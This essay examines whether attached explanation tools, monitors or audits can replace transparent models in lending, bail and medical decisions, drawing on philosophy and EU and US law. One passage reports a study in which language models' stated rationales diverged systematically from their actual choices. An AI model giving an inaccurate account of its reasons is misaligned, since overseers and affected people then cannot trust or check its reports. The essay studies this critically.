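# Can an attached audit or explanation layer substitute for a transparent AI model?

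## What a detachable oversight layer is and what it is compared with

Banks, courts and employers use statistical models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, who waits for trial at home and whose job application a recruiter reads. Many of these models are opaque. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes two causes of opacity. The calculation may be too complicated for any human to follow, or its owner may keep it secret. An organisation can keep an opaque model and attach something to it, such as a program that gives reasons for its outputs or an auditor who tests it. It can instead build a model clear enough for people to read directly, though Rudin concedes that this can take considerable effort and expertise.

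Suppose a bank's opaque model refuses a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 a year. A separate program lists the reasons, with low income first. A firm the bank hired certifies the model as fair. The model approves 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B.

The difference between those two rates, 20 percentage points, is the approval gap (called the demographic parity difference in the technical literature). It measures only outcomes, so the same gap could arise because the model uses group membership, because it uses something correlated with membership, such as postcode, or because the groups differ in ways relevant to repayment.

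Whether an honest auditor can call such a model fair depends on the standard, which can change. A US federal rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test" from the regulation on credit discrimination, as the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a practice that never mentioned race or sex but produced unequal results. This liability remains for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and in some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026). The August headlines in Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) include a new Illinois standard and a pending lawsuit against the federal rule. So the same 20-point gap could be compatible with a federal certificate for car loans but hard to reconcile with one for mortgages.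 Anyone who does not know which standard the firm applied learns little from the word "fair".

### The removal test

An oversight layer is detachable if removing it leaves all of the model's own decisions unchanged. If the bank switches off the program that prints reasons and cancels the auditor's contract, the model still refuses the same applicant, and the approval rates stay at 60 and 40.

A detachable layer can change what an applicant receives without changing what the model itself computes, as when a filter holds back a suspicious approval until a clerk has checked it. An audit may lead the bank to retrain its model, but then the decisions change because the bank acted. Detachability is a problem only because nothing in the layer's construction forces it to match the model, so someone has to produce separate evidence that it does.

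Compare a model that Rudin prints in full. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found this rule list in Florida data by searching for the list that best balances errors against length. The list itself makes the predictions, so deleting its first line changes the predictions for most young men. This is built-in transparency, meaning that people can inspect the same steps that produce the decision.

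Readable rules do not make a decision fair. The list above openly treats men and women differently at age 18. To address this problem, *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) presents a variant of CORELS that searches for rules with both low error and low unfairness. A bank could publish a three-line lending rule and still approve 60 applicants from one group and 40 from another.

A detachable layer can be an explanation, a monitor or an audit. An explanation accounts for a decision after the model has made it. A monitor checks the model's inputs and outputs as it runs, and raises an alarm or withholds an output. An audit assesses the system against stated criteria to hold someone accountable. The bank's hired firm does audits, as would an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee.

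Large language models are somewhat harder to fit into this scheme. Many of them write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) lists this text among the after-the-fact explanations. That classification is doubtful under the removal test, because the model produces the text on the way to its answer, and suppressing the text can change the answer. A second program that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious passages is clearly detachable.

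### Three ways to print reasons

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision, produced afterwards by a separate procedure. The bank can choose among several such procedures, which produce different kinds of statement.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the inside of a model, only the ability to run it. For the refused applicant, the program makes several thousand altered copies of the application, with some details changed or blanked out, and runs each copy through the bank's model. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real application. Then it fits a small linear model to the results and prints the few details with the largest coefficients. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

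Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the bank's model, z an altered copy and π(z) the copy's closeness weight, with a cap on how many details g may use. For a forest of 1,000 decision trees and 5,000 copies, this took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds on a laptop.

The result is a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one, here only for applicants similar to the one in question. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the original. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the whole model, and Rudin objects to the entire approach for the same reason. *Machine Learning approach for Credit Scoring* (2020) uses the same combination as the loan example, attaching LIME to an opaque credit classifier.

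SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), divides the difference between a score and the average score among the model's inputs. Suppose a bank's average applicant scores 60, the refused applicant scores 42, and the model uses only income and debt. SHAP then has to divide the 18 lost points between those two inputs. If it considers income first, the expected score drops from 60 to 55, and adding debt lowers it to 42, so income accounts for 5 points and debt for 13. If it considers debt first, the score drops from 60 to 57, and adding income lowers it to 42, so debt accounts for 3 points and income for 15. SHAP averages the two orders and reports a loss of 10 points from income and 8 from debt. Ten inputs would have more than 3.6 million orders, so programs usually estimate the average or use shortcuts that particular types of model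 allow.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of sharing out the points meets three conditions, including that the shares add up to the actual score and that a detail's share never falls when the model changes to rely on that detail more. But the shares still depend on how the calculation represents "income not yet known". *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) catalogues several options: retraining the model without the detail, averaging over the values it could take, or borrowing the value from a reference applicant. These options lead to different answers, so two competent analysts can give the same applicant different numbers without either making a mistake.

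Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give up on describing the model's workings at all. Their kind of explanation names a change that would have reversed the outcome: with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, the applicant would have had the loan. To find such a change, a program holds the model fixed and searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

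λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the score the applicant needed and d measures how far x′ lies from the real application x. The program raises λ until the altered application's score is close enough to y′. Somebody must choose d, and Wachter and colleagues use one that scales each change by how much that detail typically varies in the data, then adds the changes up. This measure favours altering few details. Usually more than one alteration would work; for example, a smaller debt might have served as well as a larger income.

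They tried the method on a network that predicts law students' grades. For both black students in their printed sample, the nearest favourable record differed in race as well as in test score, which showed that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the prediction was independent of race, because a counterfactual describes only some of the factors a decision depends on.

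Each of these printouts concerns one application, so the refused applicant could study all of them and never learn that the model approves 60 in group A and 40 in group B. Wachter and colleagues themselves recommend large-scale statistics over explanations of single decisions for systematic bias.

### Accountability, legitimacy and some neighbouring words

The standard account of accountability comes from the study of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Transparency is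 also not enough for accountability, because publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise it.

In the loan case the actor is the bank, because a model has no conduct to justify and nothing to lose. The printed sheet supplies at most the account, and arguably not even that, since "income: minus 10 points" describes a calculation without defending it. The applicant cannot question the sheet, and the bank faces no consequences if the sheet is wrong. An audit can go further, because the hired firm can question the bank's staff and judge the model. Somebody still has to act on the verdict, though not necessarily the auditor. Bovens points to ombudsmen and audit chambers, which expose mismanagement and leave enforcement to parliament. A published rule list also supplies only the account. It gives readers far better material for questions, but no power to make the bank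 answer them.

Legitimacy is the rightful standing to exercise power over others, whereas perceived legitimacy is the belief that someone has that standing. A certificate on the bank's website may strengthen that belief whether or not the firm ever examined the approval gap. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites an older description of auditing as turning untrustworthy practices into ones with which the public can be "comfortable". That comfort is a state of the public, so finding out whether it is well founded requires examining the bank.

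Disclosure, transparency and auditability are also often confused. Disclosure means that the owner releases information, either to everyone or to a chosen few. In the glossary of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) define a model as transparent if an observer can trace the whole path from any input to its result. Verma and colleagues use "transparency" to mean that information about a system is available, which is closer to disclosure. A system is auditable if independent assessors can evaluate it against set standards, whether or not anyone can follow how it works.

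In practice, a model can have one of these properties without the others. A company can disclose every weight of a language model without helping readers understand why it gave a particular answer. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, is the reverse case. Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand the model if it were not a trade secret. The bank's model may be auditable without being disclosed or transparent, provided the bank keeps good records and lets the auditor see them.

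### Substitute for what, and for whom

The question of whether an attached layer can replace a transparent model can't be answered without saying what the replacement is for. Afroogh and colleagues criticize explanation research for pursuing trust for users, debugging tools for developers and accountability for regulators under one name, although these goals conflict. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 58.8% named trust among their goals, 52.9% named debugging and only 8.8% mentioned compliance with regulations. The sample is small, but it suggests that few users of explanation tools chose them with a regulator in mind.

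Debugging is the least demanding use of an oversight layer, because an engineer can check a rough hint against the model and the data. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". The training data confirmed the problem, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, almost all of them atheist. An engineer could see from this that the classifier would be useless elsewhere, even if the explanation was not perfectly faithful.

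Someone contesting a refusal needs the actual reason, and US law already requires lenders to give it. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) advises that a bank that doubts whether an applicant's income will continue may not write "insufficient income" on the notice, since the current income was sufficient. A surrogate's explanation could be nearly right and still be useless to this applicant. She may also need more than an explanation. Colorado's new rules, as described in National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), treat disclosure, correction of wrong data and human review as separate duties, though a federal court has restricted enforcement for now.

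Certification concerns all of a model's decisions, including those that nobody has examined. An opaque model is not always at a disadvantage here, because an auditor can calculate the approval gap from a complete list of decisions without understanding any of them. It is much less clear what else an auditor can establish this way.

Public trust is the easiest purpose for a layer to achieve, since a persuasive explanation may produce the same confidence as a true one. Ribeiro and colleagues cite evidence that explanations increase people's acceptance of film recommendations. This finding concerns perceived legitimacy, and it would also hold for a bank with a bad model.

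The transparent alternative also has to exist. Lending and bail have transparent models, such as rule lists and short scoring tables. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, acknowledge that no one knows how to build an equivalent of a large language model that is readable by design. For large language models, the alternatives to an attached layer are therefore using the model without one or not using the model.

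## What people affected by a decision are owed

An applicant who asks why a bank refused her a loan may want to know what to change before she applies again, or she may suspect a mistake in her file or unfair treatment. An explanation that helps with one of these could be useless for the others, so it matters what the bank owes her. Philosophers and lawyers have given different answers, some of which would let the bank keep its opaque model.

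### The charge of insincerity

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that tools such as LIME cannot give people what they want when they ask for reasons. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A person who asks why wants the reason that actually produced the decision. Lawmakers encourage this expectation. A Canadian bill of 2022, which never became law, would have made organisations state the "principal factors" behind a prediction.
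2. The tool responds with the reasons of a surrogate, which cannot match the original everywhere.
3. The tool selects the surrogate for its agreement with a decision that already exists, so the surrogate's reasons need not be the original's.
4. Anyone who presents those reasons as the reasons for the decision is therefore passing off one model's rationale as another's.

Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design", and add that they don't mean to credit software with motives.

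The paper's main example is an imaginary law school that admits students by grade average and score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. On 150 invented applicants, a small neural network makes six errors and a straight-line rule makes nine. The school uses the network but explains its decisions with a straight line that closely matches the network's curved boundary near the average applicant and diverges from it further out. An applicant with an LSAT score of 175 would conclude from the line that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4, so she could reapply with a 3.2 and be rejected again.

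They also imagine a prisoner who asks a court clerk why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the missing diploma as the reason. If the successful prisoners had also all worn blue T-shirts, the lack of a blue T-shirt would have fitted the data equally well.

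This comparison is unfair to LIME in one respect, because the clerk can only look at decisions the judge has already made, whereas LIME can test altered applications on the bank's model. If T-shirt colour were an input with no effect, LIME would have a decent chance of revealing that. Giving two applicants different reasons is also not obviously a sign of insincerity, though Babic and Cohen treat it as one. An opaque model may really weigh debt heavily for people who earn £30,000 and barely at all for people who earn £90,000.

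The charge of deception applies most clearly to how the bank presents the explanation. If the bank says that a simplified model suggests low income counted most, it deceives nobody, but the applicant still doesn't know whether the simplification is accurate in her case. The charge largely doesn't apply to counterfactuals such as "with £45,000 you would have had the loan", which describe the bank's own model. Babic and Cohen confine their criticism to LIME and similar tools.

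Suppose a hospital's opaque model labels a patient's tumour malignant. The argument in the loan case depends largely on guidance for next time, but such guidance hardly matters here because the patient can't change his tumour to get a different result. He needs the label to be right. A misleading explanation could still hurt him if it persuaded his doctor to skip a biopsy.

### Justifying a decision without describing it

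Perhaps a bank that refuses someone a loan owes them a good reason, but not necessarily the reason its model refused. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whose view Babic and Cohen discuss at length, argues that the bank may not know which inputs led to the refusal, but it can truthfully say that the applicant's income or credit score was too low. Either would be a legitimate ground for refusal, and Hadfield thinks that is enough.

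This depends on a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Another legal scholar, Mathilde Cohen, argues that judges mostly have to give normative reasons, and that the law seldom requires these to be the ones that moved them.

Babic and Cohen reply with an example of two pilots flying in sequence. The pilot behind needs to know why the leader slows down so that he can predict when it will happen again. If the leader slowed because of cloud but says it was because of the distance between the aircraft, they may collide the next time they meet cloud, even if distance is a reasonable reason to slow down. Babic and Cohen also describe a racist judge who cites lack of remorse to justify harsh sentences, but only when the defendant is Black. Each of the judge's opinions would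 pass review if read on its own.

Both replies apply to the loan. Suppose the bank's model refused the applicant because of their postcode, but the bank cited their income, which was low. The applicant finds a job that pays £45,000, applies again and is refused again. Or suppose the model ignores low income for applicants in group A but penalises it for those in group B. Every refusal letter would then contain a true and lawful reason, and nobody could detect the unequal treatment without comparing the refusals with the approvals.

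More recently, though, Babic and Cohen have moved some way towards Hadfield. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that what matters to people is a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation. They still reject LIME and SHAP, which in their view supply neither the motivating reason nor a moral argument. In their example, an algorithm has placed a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. They argue that people, not software, should defend his place, by appealing to such things as medical need, the chance of a successful transplant and a refusal to consider race. In an extreme version, 50 older white patients in poor health occupy the first 50 places and 50 younger, healthier Black patients occupy the rest. They say it's hard to see what could justify that, but leave open whether a neutral procedure, such as a lottery, might.

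A justification of this kind would make the bank defend its lending policy and the gap between 60% and 40%. It would do much less for an applicant whose file contains the wrong income. She needs to know what information the model used about her, and a good argument for lending by income won't reveal the error. The argument might also not match what the model does. Babic and colleagues recognise that organisations can use justifications merely to placate people, and say they would not defend the practice on that basis.

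Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends post-hoc tools. He thinks people can often assess a decision from an explanation that is short enough to grasp and predicts how the system will treat other inputs. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that mattered to most members, such as protecting local recreation areas. Brain scans of the members during the vote would be more complete but much less useful. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Zerilli recommends treating a complicated system as if it had beliefs and aims. For example, we can say that a chess program moved its knight because it ranked that move above the alternatives, and a chess player can use that explanation to judge the move.

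The requirement to predict rules out explanations that are merely plausible. If the stated factors really produced the decision, someone who knows them should be able to predict the result when the same situation recurs. Zerilli gives the example of a classifier that, according to LIME, told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photograph. Snow has nothing to do with whether an animal is a wolf, so anyone can dismiss the classification as unjustified without tracing the calculations. Zerilli asks only that predictions based on the stated factors be at least as accurate as those based on the reasons human officials give. He admits that measuring this for humans may be impossible, which leaves the threshold rather vague.

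Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race, and an explanation cites race. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the model's scores. In lending, an explanation might cite postcode when the model uses something correlated with it, such as the type of bank account. That explanation might correctly predict thousands of refusals, but an applicant who moved house because of it could be refused again because her account type hadn't changed.

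So an explanation for her has to predict what happens when one detail changes, as well as what happens across the existing pool of applicants. With that requirement added, Zerilli's test comes close to the guidance that Babic and Cohen want, and the law school's straight line fails both standards at an LSAT score of 175. Much of the dispute between them is then about how well particular explanations predict, which people can measure.

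For a tumour classification, Zerilli would accept an explanation by example, such as that the model classed the tumour as malignant because it resembles particular earlier malignant tumours. A doctor can look at the earlier cases and disagree. But Zerilli also discusses a system that found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treat asthmatics more aggressively. A short, accurate explanation of the model would be that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor who took this at face value might send a vulnerable patient home. Making the model transparent would make the odd rule easier to notice, but it would not show the doctor how hospitals treat asthmatics.

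### Judging the account that is given

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model's written reasons for its choices can serve as evidence in an audit, even if they are post hoc. They acknowledge the dispute over whether these reasons reflect the model's computation. But they adopt Bovens's idea of accountability, in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, and argue that the forum judges the explanation it receives because it can't observe internal processes anyway. They therefore treat the model as a "proxy actor", which they say is a device for auditing and gives the model no moral standing.

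In one study, researchers trained versions of three fairly small models either on everyday norms about fairness and cheating or on inverted versions of those norms. They then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether a digital assistant that discovers a user's hidden addiction should tell the user's partner. In all three, training on the inverted norms shifted the models' rationales from safety towards self-interest. This suggests that rationales can carry traces of the training data, which an investigator might well want to follow.

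Two other findings make it hard to accept a model's rationale as an account of its conduct. The models' chosen actions diverged systematically from their stated rationales, and the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, could override patterns produced by training. A parliamentary committee would stop relying on an official's reasons if they regularly failed to match her actions. Questioning an actor is also of little use if nobody can check the answers. If the bank forwards a model's rationale to an ombudsman, it is vouching for that rationale and should be able to say why.

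Nicholson Price raises the same difficulty in a 2025 review of Babic and Cohen for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews. He notes that users can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer but may not be able to trust the reply.

Still, some rationales are easier to check than others. A radiologist can look at the scan to check a model's statement that a tumour has an irregular edge. But if a model gives unstable employment as the reason for refusing a loan, the ombudsman can confirm only that the applicant has changed jobs often, not that this affected the decision. To check that, someone would have to rerun the application with a different employment history.

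### Opaque people and the checks around them

Human decision-makers can be opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence of this in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* and worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people demand less explanation from judges, recruiters and doctors than from automated systems because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

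Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the argument of Zerilli and Knott's group to two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from it. The second doesn't obviously follow from the first, since people might tolerate opacity in judges only because they can't get rid of it, as Babic and Cohen argue. Nobody can oblige judges to report motives they can't discern themselves, but a bank that lends by a short formula can report precisely what the formula used. Babic and Cohen conclude that simple models should be the default and that anyone who wants an opaque one should have to show a need for it, though they don't call for a general ban.

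This reply works only where a simple model can do the job, so it gives a refused borrower a strong complaint and someone who objects to a large language model a much weaker one. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a limited double standard, under which algorithms should meet the higher requirement only in two kinds of situation.

In a later paper, Zerilli argues that if a machine takes over a human office, the norms of that office should apply to it unless some special feature of the machine outweighs them. Courts are the usual model. Babic and colleagues describe how an American federal appeals judge reviews a trial. She normally accepts the facts as the trial court found them and checks the stated reasons for legal errors. She does not investigate what really moved the trial judge, barring something as extreme as a bribe.

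A court appeal works because the trial judge gives written reasons, the losing party has the right to challenge them, and a second judge who took no part in the decision can overturn it. If a bank replaces a loan officer with a model and attaches a program that prints reasons, it has reproduced only the written reasons. To claim parity with a court, it would have to add a reviewer with the power to grant the loan. That reviewer could also resubmit the same case to the model with one fact changed, which no appeals judge can do. This seems a good reason to expect more from machines, at least in this respect.

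Medicine has a simpler outside check, the second opinion. A radiologist can read the scan without seeing the model's label, and if the two disagree, the hospital can order a biopsy. Nobody has to understand the model for this to work. The argument from human institutions is therefore more convincing for the tumour than for the loan, because a second bank may well buy its scores from the same company.

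### Reliability instead of reasons

Doctors and patients already rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers are still working out how it relieves pain. That trust comes from clinical trials and the institutions that run and judge them. Babic and colleagues also cite the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in a 2019 article on black-box medical decisions that tested accuracy can matter more than the ability to explain where medicine's causal knowledge is incomplete.

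Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma took a similar position in their 2021 paper *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* They hold that a doctor can have good grounds to believe a result if the process behind it is reliable, even if no one can follow that process. But they argue that someone still has to deliberate about what to do for the patient before acting on the result, because a reliable diagnosis doesn't settle that.

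This is persuasive for the tumour. Biopsies show whether the model was right, a hospital can count its errors, and both the hospital and the patient want few of them. But the pneumonia example shows how the count can mislead. Patients with asthma did recover more often, so the system would have looked accurate on past records. The danger appears only if doctors use its predictions to decide who gets less care. A trial comparable to a drug trial would test what happens when doctors follow the model.

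The refused loan is a harder case. The bank finds out whether the people it lends to repay, but it usually never learns whether those it refused would have repaid, so its records contain much better evidence about approvals than about refusals. Even an accurate model might produce the 20-point gap, or make a mistake when a file contains a false entry. People also take paracetamol because they want its effects, whereas the applicant never chose the bank's model. The bank may gain from defending a refusal she wants to overturn, a conflict of interest that the computer scientist Sebastian Bordt and his co-authors have examined. The model's reliability gives her a reason to think that most refusals are sound, but she asked about her own.

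### What the law requires

The law has adopted parts of several of these positions. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person consents to, but the company must then let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

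The EU Court of Justice settled much of that disagreement in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated the customer a poor risk. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

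A counterfactual calculated on the scoring model itself would therefore probably satisfy Article 15, at least as part of the answer. Whether a surrogate's reasons would do so is unsettled. The words "actually applied" count against a surrogate unless the company can show that it matches the scoring model in the case at hand. Publishing a transparent model could also fail if the customer couldn't understand its coefficients.

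The cancer patient will often have no claim under these provisions, because a doctor makes the diagnosis and the model only assists. But the same court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it, and a patient could conceivably argue that a model's output counts too if the doctor always follows it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a narrower right. When an organisation uses certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, to make a decision that seriously and adversely affects someone, that person can ask it for a clear explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision". A bank could describe the system's role without an explanation tool, but it is unsettled whether a surrogate's list of factors would count as the main elements. The right covers a list of sensitive uses and generally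 excludes diagnostic software that the Act regulates as part of a medical device.

Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, but it gives affected people nothing directly. It doesn't require the model itself to be readable, so a post-hoc tool could probably form part of compliance, provided the instructions are accurate about the tool's limits.

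The Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 13. They now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

American law is older and in some ways more demanding. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". This rules out Hadfield's solution in credit decisions, because a legitimate reason that played no part in the refusal would not accurately describe those factors.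 Price's Jotwell review cites the Fair Credit Reporting Act as an example of a law that relies on interpretable models. That seems overstated, since the Act requires lenders to disclose key factors behind certain credit scores but doesn't require a particular kind of model.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied the notice duty to AI in circulars of 2022 and 2023. It said that a complex algorithm did not excuse vague reasons and that lenders could not just tick the nearest item on a sample form. In a footnote to the 2022 circular, it added that lenders who use post-hoc methods must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. It would be unwise to rely on these circulars now, because the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and circulars don't bind lenders in any case. Lenders must still meet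 the duty itself, which comes from the statute and the regulation.

No rule forbids American lenders from using LIME or SHAP to find the reasons they state in an adverse action notice. But those reasons must be factors that the lender's own model scored, so if the tool identifies the wrong factors, the notice is inaccurate even if the tool worked as designed.

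## Whether an approximate explanation can tell how a model decides

Rudin wants people to stop using tools such as LIME for serious decisions because a surrogate can name the wrong factors. Several philosophers reply that an account can be partly false and still teach people how something works. A more recent mathematical result complicates both positions because it applies even to explanations that are entirely true.

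### Rudin's argument from fidelity

Rudin relies on four claims:

1. An explanation that gave the same answer as the model in every case would be a copy of the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. Any explanation that falls short of this is wrong in some cases.
3. The person reading the explanation can't tell which cases those are.
4. People need reliable explanations of high-stakes decisions.

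She concludes that high-stakes decisions require models people can read directly. She also claims that these models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones, which, if true, makes her conclusion easier to accept.

Rudin writes that a completely faithful explanation "would equal the original model" (quoted in Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring 2025, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*). This is nearly true by definition for a surrogate model, and in tests surrogates do fall short of the original. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites tests from 2019 in which the best method agreed with the opaque model in just under 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse.

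At 85% fidelity, the surrogate would disagree with the bank's model on roughly 15 of every 100 applicants. The bank could find those 15 by running both models on every application. But the explanations for the other 85 might also be wrong, because fidelity measures only whether the two models' answers match and, as Babic and Cohen point out, a surrogate can reach the same answer for different reasons.

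Other popular methods share LIME's problem. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight methods, including LIME, a common version of SHAP and several gradient-based methods, all approximate the model in the neighbourhood of one case. They differ only in how they define the neighbourhood and measure the error.

Counterfactuals are an exception, since they describe the bank's own model. They leave out almost everything it does, but an incomplete statement needn't be wrong, so Rudin's second claim doesn't apply to them. Anyone who criticises true counterfactuals has to argue that they tell the applicant too little.

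### Simplifications that scientists keep

Scientists often use descriptions they know to be false. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, assumes that its molecules never interact. Real molecules do interact, but the law still helps students understand gases. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealization. The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that LIME idealizes an opaque model in much the same way.

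Fleisher points to several similarities between LIME and simplified scientific models. LIME's linear model is simple enough for people to follow. It sets minor influences to zero so that readers know to ignore them. It also concentrates on small changes to an application, since an applicant can more easily earn slightly more than acquire a different financial history. Biologists make equally drastic simplifications when they study why vampire bats share food. Some of their models assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually, because this makes it easier to see how bats benefit from returning favours.

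Fleisher accepts that the explanation isn't the model and is sometimes wrong, but he argues that it can still give people a significant degree of understanding. An explanation could therefore be good enough for a serious purpose without being right everywhere. He requires it to agree closely with the model around the case in question, and he acknowledges that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which factors mattered most.

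The comparison with physics is weakest on Rudin's third claim. Physicists know that the ideal gas law works well at low pressure and high temperature, and they use a more complicated equation elsewhere. An applicant who receives a list of factors usually isn't told where the list may be wrong. The bank could provide that information, and it is arguably in a better position than the physicist to find it, because it can run its model on any hypothetical application.

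Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is no objection, but thinks researchers need a way to separate good idealizations from deceptive ones. Her example is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the national health institute assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The institute later dropped the assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms.

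Her framework covers the purpose an explanation serves, the kind of idealization it uses, the values that justify that kind, how to turn those values into a measurable rule, and how to present the result to users. For the kind of idealization Fleisher has in mind, the rule is that a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. The gas law satisfies this rule under the right conditions, because adding terms for interactions between molecules barely changes the answer.

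The same test could work for a loan. Suppose LIME lists income and debt as the factors behind a refusal and omits postcode because its settings allow only two factors. Anyone who can run the bank's model can check whether the omission matters by changing the applicant's postcode. If the model would refuse her at any postcode, the omission is harmless. If it would approve her at a different one, postcode affected the decision, and LIME's explanation is misleading even if income and debt mattered too.

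Sullivan concludes that leading methods for ranking factors and for giving counterfactuals commonly fail as idealizations, though she suggests ways to repair them. Her analysis is qualitative, so it doesn't give a failure rate. In effect, she rejects Rudin's inference that an explanation that is wrong somewhere is unfit for use, but she shares much of Rudin's dissatisfaction with current tools.

### What doctors gain from approximate explanations

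Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations as useful to doctors. Like Fleisher, they grant that such explanations only approximate the model, but they argue that an explanation can help doctors without being exact. They claim that approximate explanations can make doctors more accurate, improve their working understanding of a system and help them justify their decisions.

Their main evidence on accuracy is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays using an AI system. Some radiologists also saw saliency masks, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the system's output. Those radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who used the opaque system alone. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

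This is a substantial benefit, but it doesn't show that the masks correctly described how the system reached its answers. A mask could help simply by drawing a radiologist's attention to the right part of the lung. Rudin objects that a mask shows at most which part of an image a network uses, not how it uses it. A 2021 study by Wang and Yin is more relevant to whether explanations describe how a model decides, because it found that explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed.

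Hatherley and colleagues also report a good deal of evidence against their position. In one study, explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. In another, explanations sometimes increased automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for further information. In a third, people working with an AI system sometimes performed worse with explanations than without. Explanations may also fail to reveal that a model relies on a coincidental pattern in its training data.

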